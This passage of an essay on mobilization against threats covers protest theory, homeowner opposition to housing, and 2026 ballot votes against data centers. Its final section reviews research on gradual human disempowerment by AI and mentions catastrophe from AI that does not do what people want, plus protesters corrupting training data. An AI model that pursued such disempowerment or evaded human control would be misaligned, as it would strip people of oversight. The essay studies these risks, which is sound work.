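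In Almeida's account, threatened people protest only if they also have what he calls a resource infrastructure, which includes organizations, money, communication networks, allies and experience of earlier protests. These resources are unevenly spread, which helps explain why most grievances never lead to a campaign. Almeida moved outside allies from the list of opportunities to the list of resources because activists can seek them out. The change is reasonable, but it makes protest by a threatened group with powerful allies look like evidence that threat, rather than opportunity, caused it.

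### What the tests found

Some of the clearest evidence on economic threat comes from research on the American far right. Every state had patriot and militia groups in the 1990s, but some had many more than others. Van Dyke and Soule (2002), in *Structural Social Change and the Mobilizing Effect of Threat*, found more groups in states that had lost more manufacturing jobs and family farms.

Crost (2021), in *Economic Conditions and the Rise of Anti-Democratic Extremism*, found that rising unemployment during the Great Recession led to a large increase in the number of extremist groups in US states. Unemployment among men and among white people had the strongest effects, and most members of these groups are white men. This makes it more likely that the people who joined were those affected by the job losses, but counts of groups in each state can't confirm it. The counts also don't measure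 how many members the groups had.

To study how organization affects protest, researchers compare places that faced a similar threat. Central American governments introduced market reforms such as privatization, and thousands of local protests followed. Almeida found that protests were more likely in towns with universities, labor associations, left-wing parties, nongovernmental organizations, highways and government offices.

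A bill in the US Congress to increase criminal penalties for undocumented immigrants led to marches in hundreds of cities between February and May 2006, some with a reported one million people. Irene Bloemraad and colleagues found that the marches tended to take place where activists had organized immigrant "freedom rides" in 2003. In a separate study of four poor cities in California's Central Valley, Mora found that protests lasted much longer where activist networks were already denser.

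These studies are good evidence that organization affects who responds to a threat, but weaker evidence that organization caused the response, since the same local grievances may have produced both the earlier activism and the later marches. The Senate was also debating a path to citizenship in the spring of 2006, so the marchers stood to gain as well as to lose.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's powers of surveillance, detention and deportation. In *Clarifying the Role of SES in Political Participation*, Cho, Gimpel and Wu (2006) studied voter registration among Arab Americans, a threatened group. They used surnames to identify Arab Americans on the voter rolls of 15 counties and counted new registrations each week until the end of 2003. They compared these counts with the number of newspaper stories that mentioned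 the Patriot Act, after allowing for election deadlines and the general trend in registration.

News coverage had no uniform effect. It went with more registrations in counties with many college graduates and fewer in counties with many immigrants. The published coefficients give a rough idea of the size:

change per story ≈ −0.0072 + 0.0005 × (percent with a college degree) − 0.0002 × (percent foreign-born)

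In a county where 40 percent of people have a degree and 10 percent are foreign-born, the model predicts about a quarter more weekly Arab American registrations if coverage rises from 10 stories to 30. In a county where 20 percent have a degree and 40 percent are foreign-born, it predicts about a tenth fewer for the same rise.

Awareness may explain the difference. In a 2004 survey that Cho and colleagues analyzed, only about 41 percent of respondents had heard of the Patriot Act by name. People who answered in English and people born in the United States were more likely to know of it, although the law's detention and deportation powers threatened immigrants most. As with the Medicaid work rules, many of the people most at risk had not heard of the threat. Many immigrants also could not register to vote because they were not citizens, which may account for part of the pattern.

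Counties with more mosques per Arab American resident had fewer new voter registrations, which fits poorly with the claim that existing organizations help people respond to threat. Mosques may still have helped people in other ways, such as finding a lawyer, so an organization's effect may depend on what it is set up to do.

### Why the comparison with opportunity remains untested

Testing Tilly's hypothesis requires comparing equal amounts of threat and opportunity, and nobody has measured them. His scale has no units, so a researcher would have to decide how far a deportation bill moves immigrants toward −1 and how far a path to citizenship moves them toward +1, then estimate how likely the marchers thought each was. Van Dyke and Soule, Crost, and Cho and colleagues all compare more threat with less threat, which can show that threat matters but not that it matters more than an equal opportunity.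 *The Mobilizing Power of Grievances* compares losses with gains, but it measures only willingness to act.

Many studies also start from protests that happened. Dawn Brancati counted 310 major protests in 92 countries between 1989 and 2011 to "adopt or uphold democratic elections". A list like this leaves out stolen elections that people accepted without protest, so it can't be used to estimate how often fraud leads to protest. It also combines people who wanted elections for the first time with people who were defending them, though the hypothesis depends on the difference between them. Studies that cover every state or county, including those without protests, avoid the first problem.

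Threat and opportunity also tend to occur together. Doug McAdam and colleagues studied 11 oil and gas pipeline projects that crossed 16 developing countries. Conflict emerged most often where people faced a threat, such as environmental damage with no benefit to the country, and also had an opportunity to act, such as a public consultation. This resembles Cruz Nichols's first experiment, in which only the alert that combined a threat with an opportunity raised participation. If the two usually work in combination, it may be a mistake to ask which is stronger.

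### When repression stops protest and when it spreads it

Repression gives people a new grievance, but it also makes protest more dangerous. In Young's experiment in Zimbabwe, fear made opposition supporters less willing to dissent. In Bangladesh, the killing of student protesters helped turn a dispute over government jobs into a movement that brought down the prime minister.

Almeida's cases suggest that prior organization makes a difference. In El Salvador, the military regime allowed more political freedom in the 1960s, then held four consecutive fraudulent national elections between 1972 and 1978. People responded with huge peaceful demonstrations, but after several rounds many supporters of the center-left opposition backed armed revolutionaries, and a civil war followed. In 2011, state violence pushed a mostly peaceful campaign in Syria toward armed conflict after months of protest,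 while in Libya the same change took only weeks. Jordan used milder repression during the same period, and its protests did not escalate in this way. Scholars of revolution also find that movements are more likely to turn radical under regimes that shut the middle and working classes out of politics.

Protest probably also depends on whom the state punishes. If the police arrest only people who march, staying home is safe and most people will stay home. If soldiers attack whole neighborhoods, staying home offers little protection, so joining the opposition adds less risk. This would explain why some very violent governments provoke more resistance than moderately violent ones, though a government that is violent enough can still destroy the opposition.

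Repression probably backfires less often than the evidence suggests, because historians record the uprisings that followed a massacre but nobody can count the marches that fear prevented. Protests that spread can also fail. Tilly reports that in William Gamson's study of 53 American groups that challenged those in power between 1800 and 1945, groups that suffered violence without using it themselves very rarely succeeded.

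### The protests of 2025 and 2026

The protests against the Trump administration fit the threat account well in some respects. Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2025, so protesters had few of the openings that opportunity theorists describe. Organizers of the "No Kings" demonstrations estimated that more than five million people took part on June 14 and nearly seven million on October 18. Organizers' estimates tend to be high, but the protests were very large even if the true numbers were much lower.

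People marched against immigration raids, spending cuts and the growth of presidential power on the same day, as Tilly's idea that threats generalize would predict. A broad coalition of organizers could have produced the same mixture by inviting everyone with a complaint. The coalition included labor unions and Indivisible, a network of local groups that began after the 2016 election. Many participants had probably marched before, since according to Almeida the Women's March of 2017 was the largest simultaneous mobilization in US history up to that time.

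A rough comparison is 2021, when Democrats controlled the presidency and Congress and proposed paid family leave and larger child benefits. No crowds of similar size marched for these programs. Tilly would expect this, but the pandemic also discouraged gatherings, and people whose party is in power may think they can leave the work to their representatives.

The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 elections may provide a better test. After the new Congress meets in January 2027, laws that protesters oppose should be much less likely to pass, and protesters should have a better chance of winning concessions. If threat was the main cause of the protests, they should shrink, unless people find the president's own orders threatening enough to keep marching. If opportunity matters more, activists should start organizing for things they have never had, such as new benefits or new limits on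 presidential power.

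## Local opposition to housing, infrastructure and data centers

Local opposition usually concerns one building, road or wind farm. The people who would live beside it know what would change and can often stop it with a few dozen allies. The best-known theory is that they resist because they worry about the price of their houses.

### The homevoter hypothesis

In *The Homevoter Hypothesis* (2001), the economist William Fischel argued that American homeowners watch local government closely because a home is most owners' largest asset and its price depends on local decisions. Unlike shareholders, who can spread their savings over many companies, a homeowner has most of her savings in one building. She cannot buy insurance against a landfill or a badly run apartment block nearby lowering its value, but she can vote and go to hearings to keep them out.

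Borrowing makes the risk larger. Suppose an owner has a $400,000 house and a $320,000 mortgage, so her own stake is $80,000. A developer proposes apartments next door, which have a 90 percent chance of raising the price of her house by 2 percent and a 10 percent chance of lowering it by 15 percent. Her expected gain is

0.9 × $8,000 − 0.1 × $60,000 = $1,200

She would gain on average, but the bad outcome would cost her three-quarters of her stake. If she dislikes large risks, she might oppose the apartments even with a λ of 1. Loss aversion gives her a second reason if her λ is above 1.2. Fischel's theory therefore doesn't depend on loss aversion, and it can explain opposition to buildings that would probably do no harm.

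Homeowners seem to be loss averse about house prices. Genesove and Mayer (2001), in *Loss Aversion and Seller Behavior*, studied condominium sales in Boston in the 1990s. Owners facing a loss on what they had paid set higher asking prices than other sellers, by 25 to 35 percent of the loss. For example, an owner who had paid $200,000 for a condominium now worth $160,000 would ask for $10,000 to $14,000 more than a similar seller not facing a loss.

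If Fischel is right, insurance against falling prices should calm homeowners. Oak Park, a suburb of Chicago, began offering owners such insurance in the late 1970s, when many white residents feared that prices would fall as black families moved in. Few signed up, perhaps because owners cared less about prices than the theory implies, or because the offer itself reassured them.

### Who goes to planning meetings

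Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, read the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston and matched the people who spoke about housing to voter records. The speakers were older and more often male than registered voters, and about three-quarters owned their homes, compared with fewer than half of registered voters. About 63 percent of the speakers opposed the proposed housing and 15 percent supported it, although in 2010 a majority of voters in the same places had voted to keep a state law that helps developers build affordable homes.

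The rules for these meetings favor opponents. Massachusetts requires boards to mail notice of a zoning hearing to the owners of nearby property, but not to their tenants, so the notices go to the people most likely to object. The effort of attending seems to matter less, since the same researchers and a colleague found that speakers were about as unrepresentative after the meetings moved online in 2020 as before.

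Hall and Yoder, in *Does Homeownership Influence Political Behavior?*, came closer to isolating the effect of owning a home. They followed about 18 million people in Ohio and North Carolina through property and voting records. People voted substantially more often in local elections after buying a home. The increase was almost twice as large when a zoning question was on the ballot, and it was larger for buyers of more expensive homes. This is good evidence that people act to protect an investment, and it is based on voting records rather than stated intentions. But it doesn't show whether owners vote to prevent losses or to obtain gains.

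### House prices, change or developers

Marble and Nall (*Where Self-Interest Trumps Ideology*, 2021) surveyed people in large American metropolitan areas and found that liberal homeowners tended to support government help with housing but oppose dense housing near their own homes. On dense housing nearby, owning a home mattered more than political beliefs, as Fischel would expect.

Fischel's theory has more trouble explaining opposition from renters. *When Do Renters Behave Like Homeowners?* (Hankinson 2018) used a national survey of more than 3,000 people and an exit poll of 1,660 San Francisco voters to measure how support for new housing changes with distance. Homeowners were less supportive of new housing near them, while most renters didn't mind. But in cities with high rents, renters opposed nearby market-rate housing about as much as homeowners did, even though they supported a large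 increase in housing across the city. These renters had no house price to protect, but they probably feared another kind of loss, that new buildings would make the neighborhood more expensive and force them out.

Distrust of developers matters too. Monkkonen and Manville (2019), in *Opposition to Development or Opposition to Developers?*, gave Los Angeles County residents different arguments against a new building. Opposition rose by 20 percentage points when people read that the developer would probably make a large profit, twice the increase from an argument about traffic. The profit costs the neighbors nothing, so they seem to object because they consider it unfair, much as people objected to the hardware store that raised the price of snow shovels.

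The remaining motive, dislike of change itself, is the hardest to measure because almost any objection could stem from it. Status quo bias would lead people to oppose new buildings regardless of the effect on prices, but it doesn't explain why the same San Francisco renters supported more housing a few miles away. House prices are a good explanation for who turns up and votes, while rents and resentment of developers help explain why opposition extends far beyond owners.

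### Wind farms in Ontario

In 2009 Ontario's Liberal government took away most of towns' power to refuse wind farms. Because developers could now choose sites for their wind and land without local consent, Stokes (2016), in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, used the policy as a natural experiment and compared how voting changed near turbines and farther away.

Ontario's governing party lost between 4 and 10 percent of the vote near wind turbines, and the effect extended about 3 kilometers from them. Voters punished the provincial government, which had made the policy, rather than the federal one. Arnold's idea of traceability predicts this, since turbines are easy to see and the responsible government was easy to identify. Most people in the province favored action on climate change, but a slightly cleaner grid gave them little reason to change their vote. People living near the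 turbines had much more at stake per person, so loss aversion isn't needed to explain the pattern.

### The people who never moved in

Future residents rarely take part in housing disputes. Suppose 20 owners each fear that a 100-unit building will cost them $5,000, while each new household would save $1,200 a year in rent. The tenants would save a total of $120,000 every year, more than the $100,000 one-time loss the owners fear. But if 2,000 people would apply for the apartments, each has a 5 percent chance of getting one, for an expected saving of $60 a year. Most don't know that the building has been proposed, and many can't vote on it because they live in other towns.

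If a town rejects a new housing project, renters who would have benefited from it keep paying their current rent, and no one tells them what they missed. A hearing can therefore be full and still leave out most of the people the decision affects.

### How opposition to data centers grew

Data centers, which house the computers that run artificial intelligence and other online services, have become the largest local building dispute in the United States. Xataka's *EEUU ha votado en masa contra los centros de datos* (2026) reports that in polls by Heatmap, a climate news company, the share of Americans who would support one nearby fell from 43 percent in September 2025 to 21 percent a year later. It also cites a Heatmap estimate that local opposition has led developers to cancel projects worth more than $260 billion.

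Official restrictions followed, numbering more than 300 by June 2026 according to the headline of The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom*. Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it (MultiState, 2026). Residents increasingly turned to the ballot. Port Washington, Wisconsin, was the first place in the country to adopt a measure limiting data centers, according to Pluribus News' *Data center opposition spurs local ballot measures*. Early in 2026, Ballotpedia's *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures* listed five local votes planned for that year, and the total eventually reached at least 50.

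The collective action problem is easier to overcome in small towns. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, organizers needed 212 valid signatures to put a limit on the ballot, and election officials accepted only 192. According to an organizer's account in Common Dreams, volunteers went back out hours before the deadline and finished with 229. Each signature had a real chance of deciding whether the vote took place. Getting a statewide ban on big data centers onto the Ohio ballot will be much harder. Its backers had collected about 150,000 signatures by mid-November and will probably need more than 459,000, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026).

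Local campaigns also benefited from outside legal help. Conserve Ohio, the group behind the statewide petition, provided lawyers who drafted local measures, so residents didn't have to write a charter amendment from scratch. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites an estimate by Data Center Resistance, an opposition group, that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

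### The ballots of November 3, 2026

Voters in ten states chose to restrict data centers or express opposition to them in all but one local measure. Published totals differ because the trackers counted different things.

| Tracker | What it counted | Measures | Results favoring limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballotpedia | Local measures on November 3 | 41 | 40 |
| Redbud Consulting | Local measures on November 3, on a broader list | 45 | 44 |
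| Ballotpedia | Measures on ballots at any time in 2026 | At least 50 | 46 of the 47 decided by November 4 |

Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reports the first count, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports the second, and Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, reports the third. Redbud, a polling firm, says it started from Ballotpedia's list and added measures from other sources. It included voter-approval rules if their purpose was to stop a data center, which requires a judgment about motive. Reports on Ohio also differ, with some giving 21 measures and others 18 communities, because Wilmington held four votes on four pieces of land.

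WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) gives unofficial results for 11 cities and villages that voted on bans or on limits to a data center's power use, with support ranging from 61 to 82 percent. Sunbury's limit, which blocked a $2 billion Amazon project, passed with 79 percent. Voters also removed officials who had supported data centers. Piqua recalled three commissioners who had approved a Meta project the year before, with at least 70 percent voting to remove each one, and Urbana recalled its mayor.

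People who are unsure about a ballot question often vote no, which keeps things as they are. Here most people had to vote yes on a new rule to keep their surroundings as they were, so this habit cannot explain the results. In Monroeville, where a yes vote would have favored data centers, 87 percent voted no.

The measures may do less than their supporters hope because most projects that already have permits will go ahead. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), written for developers and investors, points out that limits on new construction could raise the value of data centers already built or approved. Homeowners benefit from limits on new housing for the same reason.

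### What voters said they were afraid of

Electricity bills came up most often. WVXU's environment reporter said residents who already struggled to pay were scared of what they would have to cut next. Jamil Davis, who organized voters in northern Florida, told Mother Jones that people mentioned utility bills and data centers almost every time he knocked on a door. Others worried about water, noise, pollution, the loss of farmland and tax breaks for developers.

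Higher electricity bills alone are a weak explanation for a local ban on data centers. A data center in the next county can draw on the same grid and raise the same bills, so a town that keeps one out avoids the noise but may still pay most of the increase. Residents may not have considered this, or they may have hoped that enough towns would act together.

Residents also complained about secrecy. They often learned about projects after officials had begun to negotiate, sometimes under confidentiality agreements. Unfairness explains this anger better than loss aversion does, because secrecy doesn't increase the amount of water a data center uses.

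Some opposition came from places with little to protect in the ordinary sense. In Joliet, Illinois, where Black and Latino residents had long fought pollution from warehouses and trucks, nearly 80 percent of voters backed restrictions. Activists in Memphis had earlier challenged pollution from a data center built by Elon Musk's company xAI. These residents want to gain a say they never had, rather than avoid losing something they already have.

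It is less clear how much of the opposition was to AI itself. MeteoWeb's *Data center, l'America vota contro i colossi tecnologici* (2026) reports television exit polls in which 76 percent of voters opposed a new data center in their community and 57 percent expected AI to do society more harm than good. At least 19 percent of voters therefore opposed a local data center without expecting AI to do more harm than good. Angela Huffman, an organizer in Upper Sandusky, said she did not oppose AI or development in general, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026).

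### Harwood, where the restriction became the loss

Harwood, North Dakota, is a town of about 900 people near Fargo. In July 2025 its mayor, Blake Hankey, signed a confidentiality agreement with Applied Digital, a data center company. Residents learned in August that the company wanted to build a $3 billion data center there, and more than 100 people came to the first public meeting, according to *Proposed Harwood data center presentation draws opposition* (McDonald, 2025). The council approved the project in September, and construction began that month.

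Michael Swartz, a software developer, helped found Voices of Harwood, which proposed an amendment to the town's charter. The amendment would have required independent reviews, a public hearing and written findings before the town approved any large project. It would not have applied to the data center already under construction. It failed by 325 votes to 105.

Officials and business leaders had presented the amendment as a threat to money the town was expecting. In The Straits Times' *US midterms* (2026), Councilman Chris Higgins said Applied Digital might respond by trying to remove its site from the town, putting the tax revenue at risk. The regional chamber of commerce warned of higher taxes. The data center should bring in about $1.65 million a year in property tax, six times what the town collected in 2024, according to Blueconomy's *Harwood, l’unica città americana che ha detto sì ai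 data center* (2026). That is about $1,800 per resident.

None of this money had become routine, but people had good reason to expect it, and in Kőszegi and Rabin's model the reference point can include expected payments. In Ohio, the industry could only warn towns that they would miss out on jobs and revenue, a forgone gain. Fischel's theory can also explain the vote, because tax revenue that pays for services or lowers owners' taxes raises home values.

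Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI* reports that Hankey also said that without the confidentiality agreement, the data center would almost certainly be in Fargo and Harwood would get no tax revenue. Fargo tried to annex land that included the site, then gave up in December 2025. If the data center was coming to the area anyway, rejecting it would have left Harwood with the noise but no tax revenue.

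But the choice in Harwood also differed from the choice elsewhere because the vote was on reviews for large projects of any kind, and Hankey said the cost would have been a burden for a small town. The closest comparisons are three Ohio measures that also covered large developments in general.

| Place | What the measure required | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 11 Ohio cities and villages | Ban on data centers, or a limit on their power use | 61% to 82% (median 76%) |
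| Monroe Township, Ohio | Zoning review of "higher-impact development" | 60% |
| Grove City, Ohio | Citywide vote on large developments | 54.6% |
| Sprigg, Ohio | Zoning review of "higher-impact development" | 53% |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Independent review and hearing for large projects | 24% |

Measures about development in general did worse than bans on data centers, which suggests that part of Harwood's result came from the type of question. Support in Harwood was still about 30 points lower than for any similar measure in Ohio, so the warnings about taxes, or the town's existing stake in the project, probably also mattered. We cannot separate the two with 430 votes from one town.

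Swartz also blamed the ballot summary. He told the Minot Daily News (*Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*, 2026) that someone who read only the summary would probably have voted no, as he would have. Electricity bills, the main complaint elsewhere, may have worried people less. One longtime resident told reporters that he supported the project after the local power cooperative assured him his rates would not rise. He said the project was good for the town but did not say he liked data centers or AI.

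### The statewide races and the votes in December

Several Democrats who promised to restrict data centers won statewide. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers", and Amy Acton, who promised a conditional pause on construction, won the governorship. Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia also won governorships after calling for a pause.

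These results are weaker evidence than the local measures, because voters were choosing between candidates on many issues in a year when Democrats did well almost everywhere. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of respondents called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The cost of living mattered to even more voters, and for many the two issues probably overlapped.

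More votes on whether to finance or prohibit data centers are due in Arkansas on December 1 and in North Dakota on December 15, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). The North Dakota vote may help show whether Harwood was unusual within the state or only compared with the rest of the country.

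## Would people notice a loss of human influence to AI?

Because a data center is built in a specific place, residents can petition and vote against it. Some researchers worry about a larger change that would never be put to a vote. They describe a future in which people keep the right to vote, their property and perhaps a comfortable income, but have less and less say in how society runs because AI has taken over so much work and decision-making. Whether people would mobilize against this depends on whether they would experience it as a loss.

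### How influence could shrink without anyone taking it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments, markets and culture serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people in order to function. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. In the United States, labor receives about 60 percent of national output, a share that has barely changed in a century. If AI can fill most of these roles better or more cheaply than people, institutions will have less reason to keep people satisfied.

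Suppose a government collects $80 of every $100 from taxes on people's wages and spending. If angry citizens withhold a quarter of those taxes, the government loses $20. If taxes on AI profits later supply $80 of every $100, the same protest costs it only $5, so people have much less leverage even though their rights have not changed.

People could lose influence to AI without anyone planning it. A company that lets AI make its decisions may outcompete one that insists on human approval, and a government may fear falling behind a rival that automates faster. Kulveit and colleagues also think that the obvious remedies move the problem from one institution to another. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to rely on the state even though it no longer depends on them.

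*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state that no longer depends on taxing its citizens to a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue, and urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is a poor description of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Well-off citizens with little political voice are a better parallel, and a more worrying one, because comfort makes the lack of influence easier to overlook.

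Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they stay prosperous while their share of economic and political power shrinks. People who can't afford food will notice, so relative disempowerment is the harder test for theories of mobilization. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar outcome, in which people still vote and hold formal authority but real power has moved elsewhere.

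People could also notice late and still recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that definition, the danger is that people's ability to reverse the loss weakens before enough of them want to use it.

### Who would lose influence, and to whom

The researcher Tom Davidson disputes much of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he calls very rough. He argues that even if wages disappear, some people will still own companies and other assets, and AI can invest on their behalf. He therefore expects power to concentrate in a small group of owners, executives and officials. He thinks this outcome, or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what people want, is about ten times more likely than an outcome in which AI works as intended and all humans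 still lose power.

The two outcomes may feel much the same to someone outside that small group, but they would affect mobilization differently because people could blame a few rich owners. If power instead moves to a network of automated companies and agencies that nobody fully controls, there may be nobody obvious to blame.

Davidson also argues that a slow process leaves time to respond. People will understand the problem better as it unfolds, and they will have a very strong incentive to solve it if everyone is losing. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable. But the incentive may be weak until much has been lost, and each person still faces the collective action problem.

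In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit describes how people avoid the argument that humans could gradually lose influence to AI. People who hear that workers may lose economic power reply that the state will redistribute income. When told that the state may become less responsive, they say democratic culture will prevent that, and so on. He adds that researchers at leading AI companies have little institutional incentive to pursue the question. Kulveit admits that his account is subjective, and people may reject his argument because they find it weak. Still, if specialists each expect another institution to solve the problem, ordinary citizens may do the same.

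### What people would see of each loss

Mobilization usually requires a reference point, a noticeable change, someone to blame and an organization that can turn anger into action. The table applies these requirements to five ways AI could leave people worse off.

| Loss | Reference point | Date | Culprit | Organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lost job | The job and its pay | The day of the layoff | The employer | A union, if there is one |
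| An entry-level job never offered | The career a graduate expected | None | No single employer | Few |
| Flat pay while output grows | Last year's pay, which has not fallen | None | Hard to identify | Unions |
| A decision passed to software | A person who used to decide | The day of the switch | The agency or company | Sometimes an advocacy group |
| A vote that counts for less | The right to vote, which has not changed | None | Hard to identify | Few |

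A lost job is the easiest loss to notice, and it takes away more than pay. Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India for *What is Work For?*, with support from Google DeepMind. About a quarter valued their jobs mainly for pay and benefits, while the rest mainly valued purpose, community or status. One in five would not quit even for a guaranteed income of 120 percent of their salary, so a government check would not make up for losing their jobs.

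Jobs that employers never offer are harder to see. Suppose 12,000 graduates apply for 10,000 entry-level jobs, and every employer then uses AI to cut hiring by a tenth. Nobody is fired, but the average applicant's chance of a job falls from 83 to 75 percent. The 3,000 who miss out may each assume they interviewed badly, and they can't know whether they are among the 1,000 who would otherwise have been hired. But a degree raises expectations, so they may feel a loss even though they never had the job. Blocked careers helped start the 2024 protests in Bangladesh, although students there had an explicit government quota to oppose.

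Flat pay is a forgone gain unless workers expect to share in growth. Suppose output grows by 3 percent a year for 20 years while total pay, after inflation, stays the same. Labor's share of output would fall to

60 percent ÷ 1.03^20 ≈ 33 percent

A worker earning $50,000 would still earn $50,000, but she would be earning about $90,000 if her pay had kept up with output. The $40,000 annual difference is far larger than the cuts that retirees have fought in Congress. Her pay never falls, though, so someone would have to tell her what she had missed, as with policy drift.

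When decisions pass to software, the loss of influence varies more in how noticeable it is. If an agency replaces its appeals officers with an AI system, the people who appeal may notice at once. Groups representing older and disabled people reacted within weeks when the Social Security Administration tried to move identity checks online in 2025. But someone who asks an AI assistant for advice has chosen a convenience, which feels like a gain. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that deferring to an assistant is not in itself disempowering, but warns that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well.

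A decline in the value of one's vote is the hardest loss to feel. In the calculus of voting, the retiree's vote was worth about 1 cent to her with $1,000 at stake. If AI halves how much elections affect her life, her vote is worth half a cent. Her individual influence was always too small to miss, even if she is loss averse. She could feel the decline only as a member of a group, such as citizens or workers.

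### Why people might resist

People often resist a change they expect before they have lost anything. Polls from the fall of 2026 suggest that many Americans already see AI as a threat. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, in which about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) describes an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which 65 percent saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. The table shows how opinion divided by party, with the first row from the AP-NORC poll and the others from the ABC poll.

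| View | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| High risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 55% |
| High risk of more economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 36% |
| High risk of human extinction | 33% | 40% | 24% |

Supporters of the two parties differ least on the risk that people will lose the ability to make decisions without AI, and majorities of both rate that risk as high. This shared concern is a promising basis for a broad movement. People also seem to worry about AI without having been harmed by it themselves. In the ABC poll, 57 percent said AI was bad for society, and 49 percent said it was bad for them personally.

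In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers, although disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organized revolt. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize. Jedlička also expects people to react to the prospect of powerful AI, so conflict could begin long before it has displaced most of them.

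Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and AI was one of the main issues. The resulting contract bars studios from requiring writers to use AI software or using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit. The writers had a union, a contract about to expire and a small number of employers to bargain with. They won protection before most of the threatened losses had happened, which counts against the idea that people act only after they have been hurt.

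Few other groups have those advantages. The Luddites and the writers were also defending their work, so neither dispute shows that people would fight for a general share of influence over society. Jedlička concedes that the machine breakers' direct impact was often brief and that today's protests, which include hunger strikes and attempts to corrupt AI training data, are too small to halt AI's spread. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small group with signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. The votes against data centers involved many more people, but those voters were often trying to protect their neighborhoods and keep their electricity bills down.

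The polls measure opinions that take almost no effort to give. "Human control" can also mean several things. A respondent may want someone to be able to shut down a dangerous system without thinking about whether citizens or a few executives control it. People who want government action also have little confidence in those who would carry it out. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 percent preferred the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans. Low trust may increase anger, but it weakens the belief that voting will help.

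### Why people might get used to it

Suppose AI makes goods cheaper, and wages, after inflation, rise by 1 percent a year while output rises by 3 percent. After 20 years, the average worker can buy 22 percent more, and labor's share of output has fallen from 60 to about 41 percent. Most people judge the economy by what they can afford, so they would have reason to be satisfied. Kulveit and colleagues make this argument when they warn that growth could hide a shift in economic power.

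The English aristocracy offers a parallel. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's coauthors, points out that aristocrats owned the land and had political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet largely missed out on the new wealth it created. Factories did not take away their estates, so this was a forgone gain. Duvenaud also mentions kings who became figureheads, but they fit the argument less well. Charles I of England noticed the challenge to his power, fought a civil war against Parliament and was executed.

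Jacobs's survey suggests that money could buy off part of the resistance. Most workers said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary. The median worker motivated mainly by pay would have accepted 70 percent of salary, and the median worker motivated by the work itself 80 percent. The offers were hypothetical, and a worker who chooses to quit differs from one whose employer replaces her. But if the answers are roughly right, a generous income scheme could leave many people feeling better off after automation, even though they would have lost the power to strike.

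People may already be lowering their reference points. In the survey, workers who thought AI was more likely to automate their jobs asked for less to give them up, by two to four percentage points for each standard deviation of perceived threat. For someone earning $50,000, that is $1,000 to $2,000 a year. An expectation-based reference point would produce this pattern, because people who already expect to lose a job would feel less of a loss in giving it up. Jacobs warns that the direction of causation is unclear, and pessimistic people may both expect automation and accept lower offers.

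Americans also expect AI to expand the economy but not employment, according to an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 adults (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*). If they are right, the loss should hurt less because they expected it.

Younger people might never form the old expectations. Kulveit and colleagues predict that people will stop training for work they think AI will soon do, and a student who never prepares for a career has less reason to miss it. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that people could also lose critical thinking and decision-making skills if they hand these tasks to AI. Their children would then take it for granted that machines make important decisions, as young fishers in the Gulf of California took depleted waters for granted.

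But people would need to adapt as quickly as their circumstances changed. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified model in which wages rise at first, then collapse before AI can do every task. This pattern resembles Davies's J-curve, and a fall in wages after a long rise would be hard to miss. Hopes may also rise faster than living standards. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests that many people are counting on gains, and they could feel cheated if most of the gains go to a few owners. Adaptation is therefore most plausible if AI spreads steadily over decades and most people share some of the gains.

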